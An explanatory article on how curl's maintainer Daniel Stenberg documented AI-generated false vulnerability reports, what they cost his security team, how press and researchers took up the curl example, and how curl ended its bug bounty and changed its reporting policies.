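# Daniel Stenberg's influence on the debate over AI slop in open-source security

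## curl, its bug bounty and the cost of false AI-written reports

Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, created curl and still leads its development. curl is free, open-source software for transferring data to and from internet servers. People run it as a command, and other programs transfer data through its library, libcurl. Phones, cars, toys, game consoles and operating systems contain it. At FOSDEM, an annual open-source conference in Brussels, Stenberg estimated that up to 30 billion instances are in use (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). A serious flaw in its roughly 180,000 lines of code could therefore affect many people who have never heard of it.

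A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to cause harm, unlike an ordinary bug, which makes software misbehave but gives an attacker nothing useful. Since January 2024, Stenberg has documented cases of people using large language models (LLMs, the technology behind ChatGPT) to produce reports of nonexistent vulnerabilities in curl and submitting them unchecked. Such submissions are slop reports. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) uses "slop" only for content that is wrong or misleading, whereas some critics of AI apply it to anything a model helped to make. He does not use it for the mostly accurate AI-assisted reports that curl was receiving by October 2026.

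curl attracted reports partly because it offered money for them. From 2019 until January 2026 it ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders who reported genuine vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a commercial platform. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg believes this is why so many reporters labelled their findings critical. By his count in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), the programme had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities by July 2025, an average of about $1,100 each.

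### From private report to CVE

Triage means reading a report, testing its claim and deciding how to classify it. At curl, a security team of seven experienced maintainers does this: Max Dymond, Stefan Eissing, Dan Fandrich, James Fuller, Daniel Gustafsson, Viktor Szakats and Stenberg. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) described how the team worked in September 2025.

A reporter submitted a suspected vulnerability on HackerOne, where only the reporter and the team could see it, and someone on the team replied within an hour on average. Several members then examined the claim, which took hours to days. If it seemed to have merit, they asked the reporter questions and ran the reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the alleged flaw. Most reports went no further. The team closed those without substance and moved those describing ordinary bugs to curl's public bug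 tracker.

For the small fraction of reports that survived, the team and the reporter worked out what triggers the flaw and what harm could follow, wrote a first patch and agreed on a severity of low, medium, high or critical. Only two of the approximately eighty vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed over about the previous five years rated above medium. The team fixed low and medium flaws in the public code without mentioning security, and held back fixes for more serious ones until about 48 hours before a release. It also wrote an advisory and assigned a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Operating-system distributors got about a week's warning. On release day the team published the details and the original report. Since 26 October 2026 curl has asked reporters to submit low and medium findings in public from the start, a change Stenberg (2026) announced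 in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

Rejecting a report also takes work. Under curl's disclosure policy, the team explains its reasons whenever it rejects a report, and it publishes every report after handling it, valid or not. Someone therefore has to establish that a false claim is false and give reasons that the public may read. The project's confirmed rate is the share of submitted reports that it accepts as real vulnerabilities. The lower that rate, the more of this work the team does for each real vulnerability.

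### Why a better false report is worse

Stenberg first set out the problem on 2 January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. By then the bounty had brought in 415 reports. The team had confirmed 64 of them, about 15%, as vulnerabilities, and another 77 were mostly ordinary bugs or similar. The remaining 66% were neither. Because the count began in 2019, years before ChatGPT, these figures give a baseline for invalid reports in general and don't measure the effect of AI.

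Stenberg had never found the two thirds of reports that were invalid a big problem, because the team could recognise and close them quickly. They came from people he called "luck seekers", who searched the code for suspicious patterns or ran a basic scanner, then submitted the results in the hope of a few dollars. Language models made false reports slower to dismiss. When a report is fluent and specific, someone has to open the code and work out why the claim fails, which takes longer the more convincing the report is. Stenberg discussed this under the heading "Better crap is worse". Security takes priority over almost everything else in a project like curl, so this work takes time away from fixing bugs and building features. The team also could not reject every report that read like machine output, because some reporters use AI to translate or tidy their English and may have found real problems.

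He gave two examples. In autumn 2023 he had announced that curl would soon disclose CVE-2023-38545, a high-severity vulnerability. The day before publication, a HackerOne user wrongly reported that the code changes for it had already leaked onto the internet. The report mixed details from older issues that curl had long since made public, and the user said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Because the user had admitted this, the team spent little time on the report.

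The other example, sent on 28 December 2023, alleged a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The report was neat and detailed, included a proposed fix, and came from a sender with a decent reputation score on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times and found no overflow. Nineteen minutes after first acknowledging the report, he asked where exactly the overflow happened. The replies to his questions contained more made-up details, and he closed the report that afternoon. He did not know for certain that a model had written the replies, but they showed several signs of it.

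Two hand-picked cases cannot establish an average, and Stenberg published no timings for the other reports. Later research does support the idea that polish had stopped being a useful sign of a report's quality. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that clear, well-organised writing used to go with careful analysis, so people doing triage could treat it as a sign of quality, but models now let anyone produce it. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Reports with AI involvement tended to be more complete but not necessarily more valid, and using AI to write up the report was not associated with higher validity. The sample contains only public issues, so it applies to curl's private vulnerability reports only by analogy.

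In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg was already convinced that AI code analyzers, tools that use language models to search source code for flaws, would come to work at least part of the time, and he expected even a little human checking to improve their results greatly. He also predicted more rubbish reports. The sender of a false report, like an email spammer, leaves the burden with whoever receives it.

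### The HTTP/3 report of May 2025

Sixteen months later curl received a much more elaborate fake report. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) described an attack on curl 8.13.0 through HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main transfer protocol. HTTP/3 carries several streams of data over one connection. In the alleged attack, a malicious server makes streams 3 and 7 depend on each other, and curl corrupts its own memory while processing the loop. This would crash curl or, at worst, let the attacker run code on the victim's machine.

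The submission had the parts that a security team normally has to ask for. evilginx supplied a patch to make aioquic, an HTTP/3 library in Python, send the circular instruction. The report also included code for the malicious server, which first fills dozens of streams with the letter A, and a script to launch the attack. In the accompanying output from GDB, a standard debugger, curl crashes inside a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and one processor register then supposedly holds the value `0x4141414141414141`. Since 41 is the hexadecimal code for a capital A, the register seems to contain the server's filler, which a researcher would look for as proof that outside data had overwritten memory.

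As Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience, the function does not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg (2026) adds in his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that the crash does not happen and that the register contents were also invented. curl closed the report as not applicable, but according to Brockmeier, Stenberg felt he had "wasted far too much time" on it, which he attributed partly to inexperience with such fakes.

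Harry Sintonen, a security researcher whom the software-security company Socket cited, thought the report looked convincing at a glance, especially to a non-expert. It also took up an expert's time, perhaps partly because of that expertise. Developers read a debugger transcript as a record of something that happened, because forging one used to take more effort than a bug report justified. The details were also consistent with one another. The filler in the server code matched the register, and the function's name began with the name of ngtcp2, a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3. A search of curl's own source doesn't find the function, but it could be in ngtcp2. Failing to reproduce the crash is also weak evidence at first that the report is false, because the reporter may have built curl differently.

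Projects other than curl also receive bad reproducers. In the sample that Liu and colleagues studied, maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.14% of others. That rate is too high for people doing triage to trust AI-generated reproducers without checking them, but too low to justify ignoring them all.

### What the false reports cost

In July 2025 Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that curl had averaged about two reports a week that year. He said about 20% of them were AI slop and about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. By September the team was getting three or four reports a week.

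In the July figures, about 95 of every 100 reports did not describe real vulnerabilities, but the team had labelled only about 20 of them as AI slop. Some of the other 75 were presumably ordinary bugs. These had made up 19% of all reports before 2024, but Stenberg gave no such figure for 2025. Others were what he called "human slop", meaning reports that were just as bad but that the team could not immediately identify as machine-made, though it often suspected they were.

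The "AI slop" label matters more when curl's figures are used to measure harm from AI. Without the reports that the team labelled as slop, about 6% would have been confirmed, still far below the earlier 15%. Many of the remaining reports may also have been AI-written, the bounty may have been attracting more careless people, or real flaws may have become harder to find. Stenberg's figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

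The time spent is easier to estimate. Each report took three or four team members perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes an hour or even three. If a share *p* of reports is genuine, then (1 − *p*)/*p* reports fail for each genuine one. That is 19 failures per real vulnerability at 5%, and between five and six at 15%. Multiplying these figures by the number of people and the time each spent gives the following totals.

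| Confirmed rate | Failed reports per vulnerability | Person-hours, at 30 minutes each | Person-hours, at three hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | 8.5 to 11 | 51 to 68 |
| 5% | 19 | 28.5 to 38 | 171 to 228 |

The 30-minute column is more realistic because Stenberg described the longer sessions as occasional. The overhead grows faster as the rate falls. A drop from 15% to 10% adds about three failed reports per vulnerability, and a drop from 10% to 5% adds ten.

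The calculation assumes that a failed report takes equally long at either rate. If Stenberg is right that polished fakes take longer, the figures in the lower row are too low. The calculation also leaves out time spent on real vulnerabilities. It overstates the overhead by including all the time spent on failed reports, because some of them reveal bugs worth fixing, as more than one in five did before 2024. The reports the team labelled as AI slop account for only four of the 19 failures, or six to eight person-hours at 30 minutes each.

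People who send reports face no comparable burden. Stenberg's October 2026 slides include an estimate by Contrast Security, another security company, for an AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost $128,000 to review at half an hour of an engineer's time each. This is a vendor's estimate for a business that pays staff to check its own software, whereas volunteers do most of the reviewing at curl.

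Spread over the ten weeks or so in which 20 reports arrived, 38 person-hours is less than four hours a week for the whole team, which a company would hardly notice. Stenberg works on curl full time and wrote that losing three hours still left him time for other things, but his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project. A half-hour report would use up a sixth of that time, and a three-hour report all of it. Slides published by Stenberg suggest how unevenly the work is divided. Over twelve months he had committed 1,870 changes to curl and Szakats 1,635, while Fandrich had committed 27, Dymond nine and Gustafsson one. The person who commits a change may not have written it, so these counts are only a rough guide to anyone's hours.

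The reports arrived unevenly, with eight in the week before Stenberg published his July figures. With three or four people on each, that comes to about four reports per team member. Even at only 30 minutes each, four reports would take up two of a volunteer's three hours that week. Stenberg said the work took an emotional toll as well as time.

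## How Stenberg's posts became the example others cite

Others took up Stenberg's complaint within days. On 8 January 2024, six days after his first post on the subject, the podcast Changelog News released an episode named after the post, *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. Later that month Hackaday, a website for technology enthusiasts, recounted the WebSocket report in its security column. The columnist wrote that language models add an "illusion of competence" to a bad report and, like Stenberg, thought that projects might eventually detect machine-written reports and dismiss them. Stenberg had called that prospect unfortunate for people who use AI only to help with their English.

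Both named Stenberg as their source. Other maintainers were receiving such reports too, so a similar complaint alone is not evidence that he influenced anyone.

### Seth Larson's warning

The best-known similar complaint came from Seth Larson, Security Developer-in-Residence at the Python Software Foundation. On 3 December 2024, in *Slop security reports for open source*, Larson (2024) announced a post about what he called a concerning trend. He was triaging reports for CPython (the standard version of Python), pip (which installs Python packages), urllib3 and Requests (two libraries for web traffic) and a handful of other projects. Security Boulevard's *AI Slop is Hurting Security* (2024) quotes him noticing "an uptick in extremely low-quality, spammy, and LLM-hallucinated security reports". The reports seemed legitimate at first glance, so refuting them took time.

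One such report was that urllib3 used SSLv2, an obsolete and insecure form of encryption. A tool had found the name in the code, but urllib3 mentions SSLv2 only to switch it off. This mistake doesn't require a language model, and in his announcement Larson blamed spurious scanner results and uncritical reporters as well as LLMs. He therefore used "slop" more broadly than Stenberg did.

Larson also explained why maintainers had been slow to see a pattern. The reports were spread over thousands of projects, and because security reports are sensitive, maintainers are discouraged from discussing them or asking for help. Someone who received two strange reports in a year could not know that hundreds of others had received similar ones. Larson could see the pattern because he handled reports for several projects.

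ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* set out his advice. He wanted the platforms that carry reports to block automated or abusive submissions, limit what newly registered users can submit, and stop publicly crediting people who abuse the system. He also wanted them to let maintainers publish a bad report without creating a vulnerability record for it. He told people reporting vulnerabilities to have a human review everything, to send patches with their findings, and not to use language models to detect vulnerabilities, because models do not understand code or what its authors intended.

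He wrote that maintainers should treat low-quality reports "as if they are malicious". He did not accuse every sender of malice, but the reports use up volunteers' time and add to burnout whatever the sender intended. He advised maintainers to put in as much effort as the sender had, "near zero", by stating their suspicion in a short reply, asking for more justification and closing the report.

That reply moves some of the work back to the sender, but a sender with a chatbot can produce more justification with little effort, as Stenberg seems to have found with the WebSocket report. The advice works better against crude reports than against the polished ones that worried Stenberg most. The two men also disagreed about using AI to find flaws. Stenberg had expected AI tools to become useful for this, and curl's later experience supports him.

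In an interview for IT Brew's *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025), Larson said he doubted any technical fix would work at scale. He preferred to "pull the social lever" by shaming the senders. He thought they saw a vulnerability report as an easy way to earn credit. The bounty might be a further motive at curl, but Python paid no bounty and still received some of these reports.

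Stenberg had counts going back to 2019, but only from curl, which paid for vulnerabilities. Larson described a trend he had seen in several projects, including some that paid nothing, though he didn't count it. Their accounts make it unlikely that the problem was confined to curl or to bug bounties, but neither gives a rate for open source as a whole.

Journalists then linked Larson's warning to Stenberg's posts. IT Brew mentioned the warning alongside Stenberg's 415 reports. ITPro quoted Stenberg's January 2024 post but dated it to "earlier this month", which made an eleven-month-old complaint look like recent corroboration. Other coverage, such as Gizmodo's *Bogus AI-Generated Bug Reports Are Driving Open Source Developers Nuts*, brought Larson's complaint to readers who don't follow security.

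### "We are effectively being DDoSed"

Stenberg's most widely repeated words come from a May 2025 LinkedIn post, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on 6 May. Stenberg announced that curl would ask every reporter about AI use and instantly ban anyone who sent slop. "We are effectively being DDoSed," he wrote. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send a server so much traffic that it can no longer serve its real users. The comparison describes the effect on a security team well, but DDoS attackers mean to do harm, whereas many of curl's reporters seemed to believe they were helping, as Stenberg acknowledged two months later in *Death by a thousand slops*.

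He added that curl had "not seen a single valid security report done with AI help". The team could only know this about reports where it recognised the use of AI or the sender admitted it. Someone who used a model skilfully, checked the result and didn't mention it would have looked like any other competent researcher.

It's FOSS and OSNews, two sites that cover open-source software, quoted the post at length. Larger outlets followed, and *From Reviewers' Lens*, a November 2025 study of why bounty programmes reject reports, cites May stories about curl from The Register, Ars Technica and The New Stack, along with Stenberg's blog. Josh Bressers had Stenberg on his Open Source Security podcast before the end of May and linked to the Register story.

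In July 2025, Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* introduced a public list of slop reports, with links to the originals and the curl team's replies, so others could check them. Six months later, Hackaday's *The curl project drops bug bounties due to AI slop* (2026) referred readers to that list for examples.

Stenberg also gave talks on the subject, including a keynote on 16 August 2025 at FrOSCon, an open-source conference in Bonn. Stenberg (2025) writes in *AI slop attacks on the curl project* that people filled a few hundred seats, then the stairs, then stood along the walls. According to the conference's abstract, the talk would show how such reports create "a DDoS on projects". By the time he spoke to another packed room at FOSDEM on 1 February 2026, he could assume that much of the audience already knew the story. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg called the practice "terror reporting"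 in that talk and estimated that real vulnerabilities had fallen from one report in six to one in 20 or 30.

The widest coverage came between the two talks. On 14 January 2026 Stenberg proposed removing the bug bounty from curl's public documentation, and journalists wrote about it before he had explained the decision on his blog. It's FOSS (2026) joked that curl should hurry up with its own announcement, and reported that seven submissions had arrived within 16 hours that month. Stenberg says in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026) that some of these described real bugs but none described a vulnerability. By March the story had reached general news readers through Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

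The headlines emphasised slop, but by then Stenberg's comments about AI were more mixed. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes the Swedish electronics site etn.se, which reported that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Those corrections did not necessarily concern vulnerabilities, so this does not quite contradict the LinkedIn post of eight months earlier, but it does show that the post had quickly become an unreliable guide to his opinion of AI.

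### curl in the research literature

Researchers picked up the curl example from press coverage, as several of their reference lists show. The clearest example is *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026). Its introduction uses the end of curl's bounty as the first named case. The paper's title, which is in quotation marks, matches that of a New Stack article about Stenberg that the paper cites for his "one in six" figure. The article's URL also contains the words "and fixing its bugs", which are missing from the title in the paper's reference list.

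Afroz and colleagues collected complaints from 12 blog articles, 24 Reddit threads and 13 discussions on a mailing list for open-source mentors. They identified six themes, including floods of submissions, falling quality, contributors who never return and exhausted maintainers. They then tested hypotheses based on these themes using data from 294 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The data covered 1,224,374 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, and 822,133 issues, which are public entries for bugs and requests.

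The researchers fitted a statistical model to each measure's weekly pattern in 2023 and 2024, then projected that pattern into 2025. They treated the gap between the projection and the actual figures as the possible effect of AI. Because each measure has its own model, the columns below do not add up.

| Difference from projection, 2025 | All contributors | Recurring contributors | One-time contributors |
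|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | +6.80% | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |
| Issues opened | −8.12% | −12.40% | +4.00% (not significant) |
| Share of issues completed | −3.40% | −8.09% | −10.30% |

The merge rate fell most for people who contributed to a project only once, to about nine percentage points below the projection. This fits the idea that AI lets strangers send work they do not understand. The increase in volume fits it less well, because repeat contributors sent all but about 25 of the roughly 520 extra pull requests a week. The number of issues fell, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis.

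The researchers did not observe who used AI, so other changes in 2025 could account for part of the gap. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. They found no false effect for pull requests but did find one for issues, which suggests that the issue figures were already shifting before 2025. The pull-request results are therefore more trustworthy than the issue results.

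The study measures pull requests, not vulnerability reports, which usually arrive in private. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg wrote that AI-written pull requests had not been a problem for curl, because around 200 automated checks weed out bad ones before a person has to look. The study therefore supports a broader claim about pressure on open source, with curl as an illustration.

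curl also had a part in shaping the hypotheses. At least three of the 12 blog articles are news stories about it: the Register's from July 2025 and It's FOSS's from May 2025 and January 2026. The "seven reports in 16 hours" appear among the evidence for a general flood. For all six themes, the paper dates the blog material from May 2025, the month of Stenberg's LinkedIn post. The counts from the 294 projects are separate evidence, but the chorus of complaints that preceded them was less independent of curl than it looks.

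Other papers discuss curl more briefly. Ding and colleagues call it "a representative case" and list Stenberg's account among the ten works that support their classification of AI slop. Liu and colleagues mention the end of the bounty in their introduction, along with the volunteer time that Log4j, a widely used logging library, lost to AI-generated reports. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (November 2026) cites both Afroz and colleagues and a news story about curl, so new work now draws the example from earlier research as well as from news coverage.

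Some later accounts omit details from Stenberg's posts. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), which uses curl as a case study, describes most of the low-quality reports as obvious hallucinations. In July 2025, Stenberg counted only about 20% of submissions as AI slop. Afroz and colleagues write that AI-generated contributions reduced the share of valid reports to about 5%, but Stenberg also cited worse work by humans and the possibility that earlier researchers had already found the easy flaws.

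### Why curl

Many projects received bad reports, but few could show them to anyone. In 2022 curl was already publishing its closed HackerOne reports except for the rubbish, and from about the start of 2025 it published the rubbish too. Publishing them removed the secrecy that Larson blamed for isolating maintainers, and let journalists and researchers read the invented claims in full instead of taking Stenberg's word for them. Projects on other platforms could not easily have done the same. When curl briefly moved its reports to GitHub in early 2026, the team found no way to disclose invalid ones there.

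Stenberg also had figures from before AI-generated reports became a problem. In 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote that curl had received 129 reports in two years and confirmed 17, or 13%. A maintainer who starts counting only when the problem becomes unbearable has no earlier rate for comparison. Stenberg could say that the share of reports confirmed had fallen from "one in six" to "one in twenty", which is short enough for a headline or the first paragraph of a paper.

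His phrasing helped too. "Death by a thousand slops" and "the I in LLM stands for intelligence" can be understood without technical knowledge, and "DDoSed" spread from a LinkedIn post to the title of a research paper. Editors did not have to explain why readers should care about curl, which is in their phones and cars. Stenberg was also the obvious person to quote. He observed in *The pressure* in 2026 that much of the world more or less equates curl with him.

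These are good reasons for choosing an example, but none of them makes curl typical.

### How typical was curl?

The most direct evidence suggests that curl's experience was unusual. At curl's request, HackerOne compared the project with other public open-source programmes that paid bounties. Over the four quarters before January 2026, the number of reports to curl rose sharply, while it stayed flat or fell slightly for programmes such as those of Ruby, Node and Rails, all widely used for building websites. Stenberg published the comparison and concluded that curl suffered more than the average open-source project.

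Stenberg suspected that the bounty was a big part of the explanation. But the other programmes paid bounties too, so money alone cannot explain why curl differed from them. Fame is another possibility, since a well-known tool is an obvious thing to ask a chatbot about. He left the question open. The comparison counts all reports, good and bad, so a programme whose total stayed flat could still have received more slop if other reports declined.

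Once Stenberg began speaking out about slop, many other projects told him they had the same problem. At FOSDEM, someone from a project that had never offered a bounty described a 600% increase in such reports and asked what to do without a bounty to turn off. Jeff Geerling, who manages over 300 projects, cited curl's figures in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* and reported an increase of his own. In devansh's *On AI Slop vs OSS Security*, a triage team lead at HackerOne describes reports that a decade of experience did not help him classify as real or invented.

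People with a problem are more likely to approach a speaker who complains about it, so these accounts cannot show how common it was, but they do show that it existed outside curl and outside bug bounties. Not everyone who received slop suffered from it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, recalled in April 2026 that such reports had been "kind of funny" and "didn't really worry us" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This may be because Linux has far more maintainers than curl to share the work.

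Conditions in other projects have also changed since HackerOne made its comparison. *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), an August issue of the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, describes its writer receiving 20 to 40 vulnerability reports a week to triage, almost all of them AI-written, with three to five duplicates. Many of those reports may be accurate, so the figure is weak evidence of slop, but it suggests that the calm in programmes like Node's in 2025 didn't last.

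curl is therefore a well-documented case of what slop can do to a small team, but a poor basis for estimating how much of it the average project received. Ding and colleagues' word "representative" fits the kind of report that curl received better than it fits the quantity. The example has also outlived the conditions it describes. By October 2026 Stenberg was having to tell people that the slop had gone, because a sizeable share of curl's users still believed that invented reports were flooding the project.

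## What curl changed, and what other projects and platforms did

curl first tried to change how individual reporters behaved. Alongside the question about AI use that Stenberg announced in May 2025, curl told reporters to verify their findings, as The New Stack's *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* (2025) described. Stenberg wanted to make sure that a human had researched each report. According to Brockmeier, the question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting to AI use. With a ban threatened for slop, reporters had little to gain from an honest yes.

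Bans did not work well either. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg called them toothless because a banned user could open a new account. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation score when a project closes a report as not applicable, but that only worries people who have a reputation to protect.

Public ridicule was meant to deter people whom a ban would not. Stenberg told the FOSDEM audience that it had worked somewhat but had not stopped the reports. ITPro reported that he had a "lengthy discussion" with one person he had publicly shamed.

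The obvious objection to ridicule is that a beginner who naively trusted a chatbot and meant to help could get the same treatment as someone after money. In curl's defence, outsiders can read the published reports and judge whether the sender deserved it. Nobody knows how many newcomers stayed away. Stenberg kept the policy in January 2026, when he addressed the bounty payments.

### The end of the bounty

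He had been considering two stronger measures since July 2025: charging people to submit a report, or no longer paying for vulnerabilities.

Some people wanted curl to charge a fee for submitting a report and refund it if the report was proper. Stenberg agreed that this would probably slow the slop down, but called it "rather hostile" for a project that tries to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting fees. In January 2026 Stenberg added that international payments, refunds and disputes would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. He did not rule out charging one later.

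A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each one that proved real. A reporter would gain $10 on a real report and lose $10 on any other, so half their reports would have to be real for them to break even. At curl's earlier confirmation rate of 15%, reporters would lose an average of $7 per report. The fee would discourage people hoping for a lucky payout, but also careful people who had found a real bug and were unsure whether it counted as a vulnerability.

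Stenberg chose to end the payments, and the bounty closed on 31 January 2026. It had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. For many years the money had come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that HackerOne administers. Before that, curl had paid almost $17,000 from its own funds, which probably explains why The Stack found only $16,300 in payments on curl's HackerOne profile.

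He gave three reasons for the decision. AI slop had increased sharply, and reports that were not obvious slop had become worse too, presumably because AI had misled their senders as well. He also felt that many reporters were acting in bad faith, arguing at length that a finding was critical but not helping to fix it. He hoped that removing the reward would give people less reason to send "made up lies".

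Critics worried about losing skilled researchers. AMR, a hacker writing for the bounty platform Bugcrowd, argued that curl had lost one of its best defences because other hackers had become lazy. Stenberg had acknowledged in July that some professionals would lose interest, and thought this might be worth accepting. By January he believed that the most valued reporters would still come forward. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Stack that projects could limit AI-generated reports without ending bounties, but that open-source projects might find this harder because they are open and have limited resources. Other critics said that curl was treating a symptom. Stenberg replied that the project had to protect its maintainers' "intact mental health", as Ars Technica reported in *Overrun with AI slop, cURL scraps bug bounties*.

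People kept finding real vulnerabilities in curl. In late May, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for curl. That doesn't show whether the researchers who used to earn bounties stayed, or what else they might have found if they were still being paid.

### Did removing the money work?

When the payments ended, curl also moved its vulnerability reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which already hosted its code. Stenberg thought that curl no longer needed a bounty platform and that leaving HackerOne would make the change more visible.

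The team soon regretted moving to GitHub. As Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026), GitHub sent the full text of each private report by email, which could leak it. The team could not discuss a report without its sender seeing the comments, and could not label reports as AI slop to count them. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without payments.

| Period | Payments | Where people sent reports | Reports received | Confirmed rate |
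|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | About two a week by July, three or four by September | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Eight in the month | One of eight |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |

Stenberg's assessment changed during February. On 4 February he posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". On 12 February, in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026), he wrote that reports had fallen, but that he could not tell whether the drop would last or whether the switch to GitHub had caused it. Some slop had reached the new inbox too. By 25 February the inflow had "dried out substantially".

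The return to HackerOne suggests that the switch was a large part of the explanation. New reports arrived immediately, and Stenberg wrote in his newsletter of 27 February that it felt as if they had been waiting for the inbox to reopen. Curl still paid nothing, so money could not have brought them back. Some reporters may have been used to HackerOne or never found the GitHub form.

Ending bounty payments therefore did not lower the number of reports for long. It may still have reduced the slop, since Stenberg said in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem after the return. But it was still a problem that spring for some programmes that paid. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or of low quality. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing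 software, paused its bounty in April because of a "massive increase of low-quality reports".

But quality also improved where there had been no bounty. In Stenberg's informal poll in April, people from more than two dozen projects, including Python, which had never paid for reports, said they were seeing the same trend as curl. Better AI tools could explain this, and could have improved curl's reports even if the bounty had continued. A surge could also happen without a bounty, as it already had at the FOSDEM attendee's unpaid project.

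The payments, the reporting channel and the AI tools all changed within a few weeks, so it is impossible to tell their effects apart from curl's figures alone. Ending the bounty may well have helped keep slop away, but it did not reduce the team's total workload.

### A month without reports

By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, and most were detailed and accurate enough to need proper attention. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

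On 15 June, Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July. People could still submit ordinary bug reports and code, and customers with paid support contracts would still get help. If anyone else found an emergency, he wrote, "we get to read about it in August". He also postponed the next release by two weeks to leave time for a backlog.

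curl can assign its own CVE numbers, and the rules for organisations with that power require a response to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg decided that the organisation above curl in the CVE system could step in if necessary. It never had to. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. One person emailed him a report, which he ignored. The maintainers felt relief within days and returned to features and documentation that they had neglected.

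The backlog Stenberg feared did not appear. The first report came 30 minutes after submissions reopened on 3 August, but in his 8 August newsletter he counted only seven that week, including one confirmed low-severity vulnerability.

The main objection to the pause was about security, because the pause applied to flaws of every severity. Attackers could keep looking for flaws while curl was not accepting reports from people who had found them. Stenberg admitted that he did not yet know whether this had given attackers an advantage, though he said it would surprise him. He concluded that commercial users were not worried, because no company had bought a support contract to keep access during July. But two weeks' notice may have been too short for a company to see the announcement and sign a contract.

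In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl had brought its next release forward because someone had reported a high-severity flaw, the project's first since 2023. If the report had arrived in early July, it would have waited a month unless it came from a paying customer.

### Minor vulnerabilities in public

The pause gave the team a rest, but in October about ten reports a day arrived over a weekend and the following days. Within the week, curl decided to handle low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public from 26 October, while keeping high and critical ones private on HackerOne. Stenberg estimated that the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent submissions as below high severity.

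Stenberg did not expect public handling to reduce the work on each report, but he hoped more people would share that work. Researchers had been using AI to search curl's fixes for omissions and similar mistakes whenever the project announced them. If the fixes were public earlier, researchers could do this before the release. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) explained that maintainers label each claim for assessment, then mark it as low, medium or not a vulnerability. Anyone can comment or challenge the result.

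The team had also discussed dismissing all low-severity findings, but a reporter can appeal to the CVE programme, which may issue a number anyway. One reporter had already tried this in February. Stenberg said he would instead reject more findings that depend on combinations of options nobody is likely to use.

The policy does not limit how many reports arrive, and curl soon asked for more. Max Dymond enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, a free scanning service from the AI company Anthropic. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November. The scan rated 44 of them low and one medium. Stenberg thought other people with AI tools would probably have found them anyway.

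Keeping a flaw secret offers less protection than it used to if a simple scan can find it, which partly answers the objection that public reports help attackers. The argument is weaker for flaws that take skill to find, and even an easily found flaw becomes more useful to an attacker when the report includes a working reproducer. Stenberg accepted that attackers would get a "slightly longer window of opportunity", so he limited the policy to less serious flaws.

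The change is smaller than it sounds, because fixes for low- and medium-severity flaws were already public, though unlabelled. Attackers can now see the problem, clearly labelled, before there is a fix. Many defenders find out later, because curl sends the full details to the CVE database only on release day, perhaps several weeks afterwards, and companies that rely on automated vulnerability scanners may not learn of the flaw until then.

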